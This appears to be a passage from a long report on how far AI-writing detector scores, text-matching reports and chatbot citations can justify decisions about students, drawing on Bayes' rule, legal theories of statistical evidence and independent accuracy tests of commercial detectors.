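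The standard depends on what a person can base the expectation on. Someone who has only the system's past record will make the same choice every time, so the person and the AI together can't outperform whichever of them is better alone. They can if the person also uses details of the case to decide when to rely on the system. Fok and Weld give the example of a camera's automatic exposure, which experienced photographers trust in general but override in snow. Similarly, a person reading a detector score could use knowledge of the kinds of essay on which the detector tends to fail.

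## When a result that cannot be checked may still be acted on

People often act on results they cannot check. A patient takes a tablet because it did well in trials, but cannot confirm beforehand that it will work this time. Fok and Weld's preferred standard makes this reasonable if the patient can expect to do better with the tablet than without it. But their standard concerns people who want the right answer for their own purposes, and it leaves open whether a teacher may punish a student on the same basis. Some philosophers hold that a proven record is enough to justify relying on a result, while others hold that a decision against a person needs evidence about that person, however good the record.

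### A proven record

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, argue that a proven record can justify relying on a computer simulation. Nobody can justify a simulation's result by inspecting how the computer reached it, because there are too many steps to follow. Durán and Formanek instead adapt the philosopher Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Under their version, called computational reliabilism, a researcher is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation gives trustworthy results most of the time.

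Goldman didn't require people to know that the process was reliable, but Durán and Formanek expect researchers to have reasons for thinking so. They describe four sources of such reasons, none of which depends on seeing inside the algorithm. First, researchers can verify that the program solves its equations correctly and validate its results against measurements. Second, they can test whether different models agree (robustness analysis). Third, they can look at the history of successes and failures. Fourth, they can draw on expert knowledge, which Durán and Formanek consider weak on its own. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the account from simulations to algorithms in general.

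Defenders of opaque medical software point out that doctors have long used treatments they could not explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Trusting a plausible explanation can also harm patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed they were wrong. On this view, a hospital should choose the more accurate of two diagnostic tools even if nobody can explain its results, but use it only for tasks on which researchers have tested it.

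There is less evidence that AI-writing detectors work than that aspirin does. Turnitin's tests on papers written before ChatGPT provide some validation, but years of use add little to it. The next day's weather shows whether a forecast was right, and a biopsy can show whether a scan was misread, but a university rarely finds out for certain whether AI wrote a flagged essay. After flagging 5,000 essays, it may know no more about the detector's error rate than when it started. Counting how many flagged students a misconduct panel found guilty doesn't help if the panel relied on the detector's score.

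The medical cases also differ from a misconduct case in who benefits. A doctor acts for the patient, who wants the most accurate tool available. A wrongly accused student gains nothing from the university being right about most other students.

### Ninety-nine guilty prisoners

Legal philosophers use imaginary cases to explain the demand for evidence about the particular person. In one, 99 of the 100 prisoners in a yard attack a guard, and nothing shows which one refused to take part. Each prisoner is 99% likely to be guilty, yet it seems plainly unjust to convict one on that basis. In another, a bus injures a pedestrian who can't tell which company it belonged to. The pedestrian sues the Blue Bus Company solely because it runs 90% of the buses in the area.

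A standard of proof is the strength of evidence that a court or panel needs before it finds against someone. *Bare statistical evidence and the legitimacy of software-based judicial decisions* (Schmidt, Sesing-Wagenpfeil and Köhl, 2023) puts the American standards, if expressed as probabilities, at more than 50% in civil cases and around 90–95% in criminal ones. The evidence in both imaginary cases meets the relevant standard, so it must lack something other than probability. An eyewitness who saw a blue bus drive away would normally be enough, even if such witnesses are right less than 90% of the time.

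Judith Jarvis Thomson proposed in 1986 that the missing element is a causal connection. If a blue bus hit the pedestrian, the collision caused the witness to report a blue bus, but it did not cause the company to own 90% of the buses. A detector score can pass this test, because if a chatbot wrote the essay, its choice of words caused the high score, just as copying causes a matched passage. But the score and the match pass only if the accusation is true, so a panel would have to know whether the student was guilty before it could tell whether it had the right kind of evidence. Schmidt and colleagues reject Thomson's account mainly for this reason.

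David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher suggested in 2012 that evidence should be sensitive, meaning that it would probably not exist if the accusation were false. The Blue Bus Company's 90% share of the buses is not sensitive, because it would be the same if a red bus had hit the pedestrian. A long matched passage is sensitive, because a student who had not copied or quoted would almost certainly not have produced the same 149 characters as the encyclopedia. Whether a detector score is sensitive depends on the student. Most students would not have received a high score for their own work if the false positive rate is really 1%. But some students' own writing usually triggers the detector, so a high score is not sensitive evidence against them, and the teacher rarely knows which students these are.

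Enoch and colleagues also worry that a prisoner who knows that being in the yard is enough for a conviction has less incentive to stay out of the attack. Chiao (2023), in *Algorithmic Decision-making, Statistical Evidence and the Rule of Law*, doubts that this effect is generally decisive, because people also obey the law for moral and social reasons. AI detectors may even encourage cheating, because a student who fears being flagged gains more from disguising AI use than from limiting it. Karr, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, found that detectors flagged lightly AI-edited human writing far more often than machine-written text that had gone through a disguising tool.

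Smith (2018), in *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?*, offers a third account. Evidence gives normic support to an accusation if it would be less normal, in the sense of requiring more explanation, for the evidence to exist and the accusation to be false than for both to hold. If a prisoner who was in the yard is innocent, that needs no special explanation, because one prisoner there was innocent and it may simply be this one. But if a video shows a prisoner hitting the guard and the prisoner is innocent, there must be some explanation, such as tampering. A long matched passage is like the video, because if the student did not take the paragraph from the encyclopedia, there must be a reason why it appears in both, such as an older leaflet that both writers copied.

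A detector score is harder to classify. A detector with a 1% false positive rate flags about one human-written paper in 100 even when it works as intended, so a false flag seems to need no more explanation than the innocent prisoner does. Every false flag may have a cause, such as the student's stock phrases, but stock phrases are normal in student essays and do not amount to a malfunction. Schmidt and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about COMPAS, software that estimates whether a convicted person will reoffend by comparing them with people who share certain features. It would not be strange if someone with a high score never committed another crime.

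Philosophers disagree about how this account applies to DNA evidence. Smith holds that a DNA match lacks normic support when it comes from a database search and no other evidence points to the suspect, whereas Schmidt and colleagues think that such a match can sometimes be enough. Di Bello objects in *Proof Paradoxes and Normic Support* that if DNA evidence of this kind lacks normic support, so does virtually all other evidence used at trial.

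Chiao doubts that there is a sharp line between statistical and individual evidence. Courts trust eyewitnesses only because people can generally recognise and remember what they see, which is itself a statistical generalisation. Courts also accept DNA frequencies, and sometimes statistics in mass injury cases where individual proof would cost too much. Chiao would judge evidence by how well it separates true from false accusations over many cases. Convicting everyone in the prison yard fails this test because it catches all 99 guilty prisoners but clears nobody. A detector clears most human-written papers, so by this measure its score is evidence about the essay, and the strength of that evidence depends on how often the detector's flags are right.

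### How often a flag is right

Many universities decide misconduct cases on the balance of probabilities, meaning that misconduct must be more likely than not. Bassett and colleagues argue that a detector score can never meet this standard, even when combined with a second detector's result, typical AI phrases, a change from the student's earlier style, missing drafts or a confession under pressure. Their main reason is that nobody knows the base rate, the share of papers that are machine-written.

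The effect of the base rate follows from counting papers. Suppose that a university receives N papers, of which a share b are machine-written. The detector flags a share t of the machine-written papers and a share f of the human-written ones. It therefore produces N × b × t correct flags and N × (1 − b) × f false ones. The probability that a flagged paper is machine-written is the number of correct flags divided by the number of all flags:

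$$P = \frac{b\,t}{b\,t + (1-b)\,f}$$

In an example of Bayes' rule from Bassett and colleagues, the detector catches 90% of machine-written papers and wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones. The results for 1,000 papers are as follows.

| Machine-written papers | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.9 | 47.6% |
| 100 | 90 | 9 | 90.9% |
| 300 | 270 | 7 | 97.5% |

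The same detector is right about half the time in one setting and nearly always in another. Bassett and colleagues conclude that a score cannot show that misconduct is more likely than not unless the base rate is known.

But the university only needs to know that the base rate is high enough for a flag to be more likely right than wrong. This is the case when b × t is greater than (1 − b) × f, which means b must exceed f/(t + f). With the figures above, this is 0.01/0.91, or about 1.1%. Showing that more than 1.1% of its papers are machine-written is much easier than establishing the exact figure.

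HEPI's *Student Generative Artificial Intelligence Survey 2026* (2026), from a British think tank on higher education, found that 12% of students put AI-generated text directly into assessed work, up from 3% in 2024. This is a share of students, not papers, and some of them may have included only a paragraph. If each of these students used AI text in one paper out of ten, the base rate would be 1.2%, and a flag would be right 52% of the time. At one paper in three, the base rate would be 4%, and a flag would be right 79% of the time. A base rate above 1.1% is therefore plausible, but not guaranteed for a particular course.

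A university that trusted the two error rates could even calculate the base rate from its own flags. If q is the share of all papers flagged, then q = b × t + (1 − b) × f, which gives

$$b = \frac{q - f}{t - f}$$

In the example with 100 machine-written papers, the detector flags 99 of the 1,000 papers. The formula gives (0.099 − 0.01)/(0.90 − 0.01), which is exactly 10%. In a large enough collection, then, uncertainty about the base rate comes only from uncertainty about the error rates.

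Bassett and colleagues also argue that no detector can have a false positive rate of zero, because a human could plausibly have written any text that a chatbot produces. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, makes a similar point using Bayes' rule, which gives a probability of exactly 1 that a machine wrote an essay only if a human could not have written it. But the balance of probabilities doesn't require certainty, and Schnell adds that a text can be powerful evidence if it is much more likely to come from a machine than from a person. Similarly, no panel would clear a student of plagiarism just because the student could, in principle, have written the encyclopedia's paragraph word for word without having seen it.

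"More likely than not" is a low bar. If flags are right 52% of the time, a university that punishes every flagged student will punish 48 innocent students for every 52 guilty ones. Even a correct flag may not amount to misconduct. Schnell points out that it takes several steps to get from "this resembles machine writing" to "a machine produced it", then to what the student did, and then to a breach of the rules. A student may have used AI only to correct grammar, which some courses allow. If a flag is right 90.9% of the time, and AI use on this course breaks the rules in 80% of cases, the probability of misconduct is 73%. If the flag is right 52% of the time, the probability is 42%, which does not meet the "more likely than not" standard.

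Most responses to Bassett and colleagues endorse their paper, and no detailed rebuttal seems to have appeared. Webb-Davies relies on it to explain why Oxford's AI Competency Centre advises against detectors. Glessmer, in *Currently reading Bassett et al. (2026)*, a blog post about university teaching, values it most for its list of unsound ways to confirm a score. Do, who runs an education technology company, takes a middle position in *AI detectors and the fairness gap*, arguing that a score can justify a closer look but never a verdict. Bassett and colleagues are closer to this position than their conclusion suggests, since they accept that such signs may warrant further investigation.

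### When the average does not fit the student

The calculation assumes that the error rates measured in tests also apply to the student in question. Garland (2026) argues in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* that they may not, because each student writes differently and the university doesn't know how a particular student normally writes.

Garland measures how close a student's writing is to a chatbot's by their total variation distance. This is the largest difference, for any set of texts, between the two writers' probabilities of producing a text in that set. The texts that a detector flags are one such set. If the distance is 0.05 and the detector flags 80% of the chatbot's texts, it must also flag at least 75% of the student's own. No improvement to the detector can avoid this if it uses only the text.

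If 10% of students wrote this much like a chatbot, they alone would raise the average false positive rate to at least 0.10 × 0.75 = 7.5%. With 10,000 students submitting one paper each, this would mean about 750 false flags. Garland chose these figures for illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones. By the same formula, if a detector catches 80% of machine-written papers and its average false positive rate is 1%, at most 0.01/0.75 = 1.3% of students can write this much like a chatbot. A low average therefore limits how many such students there can be, but each of them would still face a false positive rate of at least 75%.

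A flag is very weak evidence against students whose own work the detector often flags. It multiplies the odds that a paper is machine-written by t/f, the rate at which the detector flags machine-written papers divided by the rate at which it flags a student's own work. This ratio is 90 in the example from Bassett and colleagues. For a student whose own work is flagged 75% of the time, it is only 0.80/0.75, or about 1.07, so a flag raises a suspicion of 10% to just 10.6%. The teacher can't tell from the score whether a student is in this group. Garland therefore recommends measuring false positives separately for different groups of students and types of assignment.

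False positive rates may also change over time. Bassett and colleagues note that developers test detectors on older student papers, while today's students read a great deal of machine-written text and may start to write like it. Webb-Davies describes an Oxford colleague, a non-native English speaker, who learned academic phrasing from ChatGPT. An essay she wrote before using ChatGPT scored 0% on a detector, but as her English improved, the essays she wrote herself scored higher, until the detector flagged one. A single case can't show how common this is. Karr and colleagues found false positive rates of 9–15% on unmodified research abstracts from 2023 to 2025, though some of these abstracts may have been written with AI help.

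Suppose one paper in ten is machine-written and the detector catches 90% of those. If its false positive rate is 10% instead of 1%, half of all flags are wrong, but a university that relied on the 1% figure would believe that 91% were right. Uncertainty about the false positive rate is a stronger objection than the unknown base rate, because a survey can't fix it and the university can no longer estimate the base rate from its own flags.

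### Adding a second sign

A teacher who doubts a detector's score may look for other evidence to confirm it. Each independent sign multiplies the odds that the paper is machine-written, so a second one can make a large difference. Suppose 1% of papers are machine-written and a first flag raises the probability to 47.6%. A flag from an equally good and fully independent second detector would raise it to 98.8%.

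But two detectors may make the same mistakes. Suppose the second detector flags 95% of the machine-written papers that the first one caught, but also 60% of the human-written papers that the first one wrongly flagged. Its flag multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6, and the probability rises only to 59%. Bassett and colleagues compare agreement between detectors to a consensus among phrenologists, which goes too far for detectors whose mistakes differ. But a university would need to know how often the detectors fail on the same papers, and measuring each one separately doesn't show this.

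Typical AI phrases add even less evidence. If the detector has already responded to "it is essential to recognise", a teacher who treats the phrase as further evidence is counting it twice. Bassett and colleagues also warn of confirmation bias, because a teacher who has seen the score will notice phrases that fit it and may overlook signs of the student's own work.

Comparing the essay with the student's earlier work adds information, because the detector did not use that work. Bassett and colleagues reject this method because a student's writing may change with practice, illness or a new type of assignment, but Garland recommends building a profile of each student's writing from several submissions. The comparison may be more useful for clearing students than for convicting them. If the detector also flags an essay that the student wrote under supervision, its score for the take-home essay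 is weak evidence against the student.

A confession can help the panel decide whether a student used AI. If guilty students are six times as likely to confess as innocent ones, a confession multiplies the odds that the student used AI by six. Bassett and colleagues say that treating a confession as confirmation of the detector's score is like believing in astrology because a horoscope came true. They are right that confessions do not show the detector to be reliable, especially if some innocent students confess to get the matter over with, but the panel does not have to decide whether the detector is reliable in general. If the student also hands over the saved conversation with the chatbot, the panel can compare it with the essay and no longer needs the score.

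Schnell recommends gathering new evidence by questioning the student. A teacher can ask why the essay uses a particular example, change one of its assumptions and follow up on a weak answer. Some students will do badly because they are nervous or struggle to speak under pressure, but their answers still depend on what they understand, whereas a second detector examines the same text again.

### Nothing specific to answer

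Even if the university knew every error rate exactly, a wrongly flagged student could still object that they have no way to show the flag is wrong. If 97.5% of flags are right, a student among the other 2.5% can say only "I wrote it", just as the innocent prisoner can say only "I was the one who refused".

A hearing therefore does little for this student. When an accusation is based on matched passages, a hearing can clear up many mistakes because the accused student can point to a footnote or an older source. In this student's case, a hearing may uphold a false flag as easily as a true one, so it makes the procedure look fair without removing many errors.

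Bassett and colleagues argue that this in effect shifts the burden of proof to the student. Universities often ask accused students for drafts or a revision history, but a student who did not know they would be needed may have kept none. Bassett and colleagues consider it unfair to penalise a student for having no such record unless the assignment asked for drafts from the start. A revision history is not conclusive, because AI agents can now write and revise a document step by step as a person would.

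### When a wrong flag costs little

How probable a result must be depends on what someone does with it. Let B be the benefit of acting on a correct flag and H the harm of acting on a false one. If P is the probability that the flag is right, acting does more good than harm on average when P × B is greater than (1 − P) × H, or

$$P > \frac{H}{H + B}$$

If punishing an innocent student is 19 times as bad as punishing a guilty one is good, the flag must be more than 95% likely to be right to justify punishment. If a short conversation about the essay does a quarter as much harm to an innocent student as it does good with a guilty one, the threshold falls to 20%, so a flag that is right 47.6% of the time can justify the conversation. Of the three cases in the table, only the one at 97.5% meets the threshold for punishment, and even then the student would have had nothing specific to respond to.

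A conversation does this little harm only if the teacher is willing to believe the student and no record of the suspicion is kept. Even small harms add up when they keep falling on the same people, such as a student who has to explain 75% of their essays because the detector mistakes their own writing for AI's. Choosing students at random for these conversations would spread the burden evenly but catch fewer of those who used AI.

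An estimate about a whole group doesn't accuse any individual. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) uses detectors to study AI use among applicants. The researchers wanted labels with few false positives, and they found that counting GPTZero's "mixed" and less confident labels as AI use raised its false positive rate about tenfold. A strict label misses some AI use, so their results may describe only the kind that detectors can find, but this limit is tolerable in a study of many applicants.

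Such estimates can also be corrected for known error rates. If a detector catches 90% of machine-written papers and flags 10% of all papers, the formula for b gives a base rate of 10.1% when the false positive rate is 1%, but 5.9% when it is 5%. Using the wrong false positive rate can therefore raise the estimate by about 70%, but no student is punished because of that error.

Exam results can support the same kind of decision. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (2026) cites a pooled analysis of 49 studies with more than 100,000 test takers. Average scores were 0.20 standard deviations higher on unsupervised tests than on supervised ones, mainly because of tasks whose answers are easy to look up. A university could reasonably respond by supervising its next exam, which would treat all students alike, but it would have no reason from this figure to suspect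 any particular student.

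## Tests of the tools against known answers

System-level validation differs by tool. To test text matching, researchers write essays and copy passages into them. To test AI-writing detectors, they collect texts that people wrote before ChatGPT and have language models write others. To test a chatbot's citations, they open each source and read it, as any user could.

### Copied passages that the software missed

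Between November 2018 and May 2019, an international team of academics submitted test documents in eight languages to 15 text-matching systems, including Turnitin. The team had copied some passages word for word from Wikipedia, journal articles, student theses and blogs, replaced words with synonyms in others, and paraphrased or translated the rest. It scored each system from 0, for finding at most one sentence of the copied text, to 5, for finding nearly all of it.

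The best average score for word-for-word copying was only 3.2, mainly because the systems had not indexed many of the sources. Nine of the 15 scored at least 4.5 on text copied word for word from Wikipedia, but 11 scored 0.3 or less on student theses. No system found a Slovak paper from an open-access journal. The systems did worse on disguised copying. None averaged as much as 2 for paraphrases, and all but one scored 0.5 or less for translations. The exception, which compared meanings instead of words, scored 1.1. A score of 0% similarity was therefore poor evidence of original work, though several vendors said afterwards that they had fixed some of these problems.

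False matches spoiled the reports of four systems, and few reports made such matches easy to dismiss. Only four systems fully displayed a matched passage beside its source on screen, and only one did so in its downloadable report. Members of a misconduct panel often have only a printout of the report, so with most of these systems they would have to find the source and compare the passages themselves.

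### The first tests of AI-writing detectors

The best-known evidence against AI-writing detectors is a 2023 study in which Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for TOEFL, an English exam. According to Do, the detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of these essays as AI-written, but were far more accurate on essays by American pupils. Many detectors at the time treated low perplexity, which means that the words are easy to predict, as a sign of AI writing. People writing in a second language tend to use common words and simple sentences, which lower perplexity.

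Weber-Wulff, Anohina-Naumeca and colleagues (2023), in *Testing of detection tools for AI-generated text*, found a different weakness. None of the 14 tools they tested reached 80% accuracy, and the tools misclassified machine-written text as human more often than the reverse. Depending on which of the two studies it read, a university could have concluded that detectors accuse too many students or that they catch too few.

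### Detectors in 2025 and 2026

The best commercial detectors now make far fewer errors. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, compared three of them with an open-source detector. They collected about 2,000 human passages, from novels to résumés, and had four language models write similar texts, according to Chicago Booth, the business school where both work. The Decoder reports that on medium and long passages, Pangram almost never mistook human text for AI text or the reverse. GPTZero and Originality.ai wrongly flagged at most 1% of the longer human texts but struggled with very short ones. The open-source detector misclassified up to 78% of human texts, according to BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a brief on the study.

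Jabarian and Imas also propose a way for an institution to choose a detector. The institution decides what false positive rate it will tolerate, then compares how much machine-written text each detector catches within that limit. When Jabarian and Imas set the limit at 0.5%, only Pangram could meet it without losing accuracy.

Several research groups tested newer versions in 2026. Epoch AI, a research organisation, used passages of about 500 words by 99 well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, taken from copies archived before 2022. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, used abstracts from a scientific journal. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) covers web pages from a control period that the researchers treat as free of machine-written text. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut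 and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, pooled public collections of essays, news, fiction and other genres. They also tested general-purpose AI models, such as Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, by asking them who had written each text.

| Test | Human texts | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 495 passages from before 2022 | Pangram 3.3.2: 0; GPTZero: 0; Originality.ai: 19 |
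| Nakajima and Mizuno | 5,000 abstracts from 2009–2018 | Pangram 3.3.2: 1 |
| *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* | 20,100 web pages | Pangram 4: 2; an open-source detector: 1,593 |
| Desai and colleagues | 9,687 documents in English | Pangram 4.1: 0; Gemini 4 Carbon: 1 |

Pangram reports an even lower false positive rate of 0.0041%, or about one error in 24,000 documents, in *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026). The company measured this rate on its own benchmarks, as The Decoder notes in *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake*.

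The independent tests are consistent with Pangram's false positive rate of 0.0041% but too small to confirm it. If a detector wrongly flags a share f of human texts, the chance that it makes no errors on n texts is (1 − f)ⁿ, which falls below 5% once n × f exceeds about 3. A test without errors shows, with 95% confidence, only that the false positive rate is below roughly 3/n. For Epoch AI's 495 passages, this limit is 0.6%, and it should be somewhat higher because the passages include five by each author. Confirming a rate of 0.0041% would take about 73,000 human texts without an error. The two errors on 20,100 web pages are also consistent with that rate, at which one would expect 0.8 errors and see two or more by chance about one time in five.

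The share of people wrongly flagged can be higher than the share of essays wrongly flagged. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* reports that GPTZero's strictest label was wrongly applied to only 0.1–0.3% of essays from before ChatGPT. But each applicant submitted several essays, and on average 0.8% of applicants had at least one flagged. If errors were independent and occurred in 0.1% of essays, a student who handed in 40 essays during a degree would have about a 4% chance of at least one false flag. The chance would be higher for students whose style resembles a chatbot's and lower for others.

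### Chatbots as detectors

The result for Gemini 4 Carbon changes the case against asking a chatbot who wrote an essay. Older models were bad at this, but Desai and colleagues found that the best current ones match trained detectors. On a sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o, released in 2024, identified the source with 55% accuracy, while Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, reached 94%. Pangram did about as well as the best models, although the study scored it on fewer kinds of text. Bradley Emi, one of Desai's co-authors, works at Pangram. The choice of model still matters a great deal, since DeepSeek V4.1 Flash misjudged about one in seven of the fully human texts in the sample.

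Chatbots can also give reasons and quote the essay, which most detectors can't. A teacher can confirm that a quoted sentence is in the essay, but not that a machine wrote it. Some of the reasons are misleading. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text must be human because it mentioned a date before language models existed. When it used this argument about texts that AI had written from a person's ideas, its accuracy fell from 80% to 35%. A teacher who knows that a chatbot can write about 2019 would spot this mistake, but reasons based on style are much harder to assess.

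### Why results differ

Tests of the same product can give very different results. A 2025 study found that GPTZero wrongly flagged around 16% of human-written essays, according to Qazinform's *AI detectors wrongly flag human writing, raising concerns for universities*, which summarises an article in *Nature*. A year later, GPTZero flagged none of Epoch AI's 495 passages. The company may have improved its detector, but different texts and different rules for what counts as a flag can also produce such a gap.

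Error rates differ clearly by genre. In Epoch AI's test, 16 of Originality.ai's 19 errors were on fiction, where it flagged 10% of the passages. In *Pangram 3.3*, Masrour, Spero and colleagues (2026) published Pangram's own figures for an earlier version, which show a false positive rate of 0.02% for English academic writing and 0.49% for poetry. They also warn that lists, reference sections and dense equations are more likely to be falsely flagged.

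AI use is also harder to catch in mathematics. *SnapJudge* (2026) tested Pangram 4 on passages that were mostly mathematical proofs. With its threshold set to flag 0.1% of the human-written passages, it caught only 66% of the machine-written ones. A university that uses one detector for every department may therefore miss much of the AI use in mathematics, even if the tool works well on history essays.

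Length affects a detector's accuracy because a short text contains less evidence. Epoch AI's results on passages of about 500 words are therefore weak evidence of how well its detectors would classify an 80-word discussion post. Tests on short texts may likewise understate accuracy on a long essay.

### Second-language writers

The bias that Liang and colleagues found is much smaller in today's leading detectors. Masrour and colleagues report that Pangram 3.3 flagged none of the 91 TOEFL essays. This is weak evidence, because those essays have been public since 2023 and, as Masrour and colleagues warn, developers can easily train a detector on published test sets. Even without that problem, no errors on 91 essays would only show that the error rate was below about 3%.

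The admissions essays are better evidence because they came from a university's private files. In the cycles before ChatGPT, the researchers found no sign that detectors wrongly flagged international applicants, or those who had taken TOEFL or a similar exam, more often than others. But there were so few false flags that the study could have missed a small difference. The applicants were also applying to a competitive master's programme and may write better English than many first-year students.

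A comparison by Pangram, a detector vendor, supports the same conclusion. On texts of at least 300 words from Turnitin's public evaluation, Pangram reports that Turnitin's false positive rate is 1.4% for second-language writers and 1.3% for native writers, while its own rates are 0.02% and 0.00%. Turnitin's gap of 0.1 percentage points is far below 61%. None of these results covers the free detectors a teacher may find online, so a university that uses one would have to test it on its own students' writing.

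### Texts with two authors

Many students use a chatbot for only part of the work on an essay. Karr and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash improve the prose of 306 abstracts published between 2013 and 2015. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the originals, but Pangram flagged 64% of the rewritten versions and GPTZero 38%. The researchers told Gemini to rewrite the abstracts, so the result does not show what happens when a student uses a chatbot only to correct grammar.

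These flags are correct if a teacher wants to know whether AI affected the wording, but misleading if the teacher wants to know whether the student did the thinking, because the claims and findings came from people. Test designers also have to decide what counts as AI writing. Desai and colleagues count a human text as AI prose once a model has edited it, even in a collection where the lightest edits changed only about 2% of the words. Pangram calls a text AI-assisted only when the editing passes a certain threshold. Because these definitions differ, the researchers left edited texts out when they scored Pangram.

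Some detectors also use a "mixed" label for texts that seem partly human and partly machine-written. In a test on admissions essays from before ChatGPT, Pangram wrongly labelled at least one essay "AI" for 0.2–0.5% of applicants, depending on the year. Counting "mixed" labels as well raised this to 6–12%. A teacher who treats "mixed" as a milder accusation of AI use is relying on a much less accurate test than the one the company advertises.

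### New language models

Developers train a detector on text from the language models available at the time, so it may miss text from newer ones. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) tested detection on 100 human abstracts from 2010 and counterparts written by GPT-5.4. Shortly after that model's release, Pangram 3.2 classified all the human abstracts correctly but labeled 66% of the machine-written ones fully human. Pangram 3.3.2 did much better, presumably because its training included text from GPT-5.4.

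Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 language model versions rewrite 4,000 abstracts. The models came from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba and were released between June 2023 and August 2026. Each model first reduced an abstract to its key points and then wrote a new one from them. The researchers trained their own detectors on the rewrites and set each detector to flag 1% of human-written abstracts.

In 18 of 20 cases, a detector trained on a company's earlier models caught at least 85% of the rewrites by its next one. But it caught only 26.6% of those by GPT-5 and 3.8% of those by Meta's Muse-Glimmer, the two models that differed most in vocabulary from their closest predecessors. Detectors trained on newer models also missed rewrites by older ones. Those trained on OpenAI's three latest models caught almost none of GPT-4's. A developer who updates a detector therefore has to keep testing it on older models,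 which some students may still use.

Even an institution with samples from all 23 models would face a trade-off between missed rewrites and false flags. Nakajima and Mizuno first ran 23 specialised detectors and flagged an abstract if any of them did. This caught nearly all the rewrites but also flagged 11.9% of the human abstracts, compared with about 21% if the detectors had made their mistakes independently. They then trained one detector on all 23 models. It flagged only 0.8% of the human abstracts but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. When they instead adjusted the 23 detectors as a group to produce about as few false flags, they still missed one in six.

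Pangram 3.3.2 wrongly flagged only one of 5,000 human abstracts, but its miss rate on AI rewrites of human abstracts ranged from 6.5% for GPT-5 to 79.8% for Muse-Glimmer. A flag from such a detector is strong evidence that AI shaped the wording, but a clean result may be very weak evidence that it didn't. If a teacher thought it 10% likely that a student had used Muse-Glimmer to rewrite an essay, a clean result would lower that probability only to about 8%. Detectors may catch more of the essays that a model writes from scratch. In Epoch AI's test, the three detectors missed at most two of 297 texts that models had written from a simple request.

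Pangram withdrew version 3.3.2 on September 30, 2026, soon after Nakajima and Mizuno finished testing it. Their figures therefore describe a product that is no longer available, and the same will soon be true of most figures for current versions. Detectors also miss more when someone tries to evade them.

### Answers that cite their sources

An audit of a chatbot's citations simply repeats a case-level check many times, asking of each source whether it supports the claim.

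*An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces SourceCheckup, a program that splits a medical answer into separate statements and compares each with the cited sources. The researchers used it to test seven language models on 800 questions. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of the answers lacked full support from their sources. Because SourceCheckup uses a language model to judge support, the researchers had doctors check its judgments, and the doctors' assessments backed up the results.

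These percentages count an answer as a failure if even one statement lacks support. For GPT-4o with web search, the sources failed to support about 30% of individual statements and nearly half of the answers. If the unsupported statements had been spread at random, only 17% of five-statement answers would have been fully supported. They were evidently concentrated in certain answers, so a user who finds one bad citation has good reason to check the others in the same answer.

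In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists at 22 public broadcasters assessed about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. They found serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31% of the answers, and at least one significant problem of any kind in 45%.

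Answers from specialised tools still need to be checked. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, put about 200 questions to legal research tools that search real collections of rulings and laws. The tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters gave false answers, or cited sources that did not support their claims, between 17% and 33% of the time. A lawyer who only confirms that a cited ruling exists would miss many of these errors, because a real ruling may not support the claim it is cited for.

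These audits tested products from 2024 and 2025, and companies have since replaced the models behind them. Current products may well make fewer errors, but a user can check a citation without knowing the error rate.

*Synthetic Sources* (2026) examines whether the pages that AI search engines cite are machine-written. It used two detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, after confirming that both classified 200 human-written and 200 machine-written texts without error. A reader can see whether a cited page contains the claim, but the page may still be unreliable, and the reader has to rely on a detector's score to tell whether a machine wrote it.

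### Old essays and new ones

Pangram 4 flagged two old web pages in a test, and the researchers could tell that both flags were errors because they knew how old the pages were. The test shows that such errors are rare, but it would not help a teacher recognise one in an undated essay.

Nearly all the false positive rates come from old texts, because only these were almost certainly written by humans. But a university needs to know how a detector performs on essays that students write now. In the study by Karr and colleagues, the detectors flagged none of the older unmodified abstracts but 9–15% of the recent ones, and the rates varied widely by subject. Pangram flagged 2% of the recent chemistry abstracts and 27% of the recent theology abstracts.

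Hidden AI use could explain all of this, if theologians use chatbots to write their prose more often than chemists do. Scholars' own writing may also have come to resemble a chatbot's, or detectors may work poorly on current theological prose. The abstracts alone can't show which explanation is right. Desai and colleagues had the same problem with 812 recent news articles that Pangram had labelled human. Gemini 4 Carbon flagged 0.5% of them, but nobody could tell whether these were Gemini's errors or machine-written articles that Pangram had missed.

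A university could measure its detector's false positive rate on current writing by running the detector on essays that students wrote this year in a supervised room without AI. If it flagged none of 300 such essays, the university could be fairly confident that the rate for this kind of writing was below 1%. The result might not apply to take-home essays, which students have more time to polish, and the university would have to repeat the test whenever the vendor updated the detector.

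## Experiments on people checking AI answers

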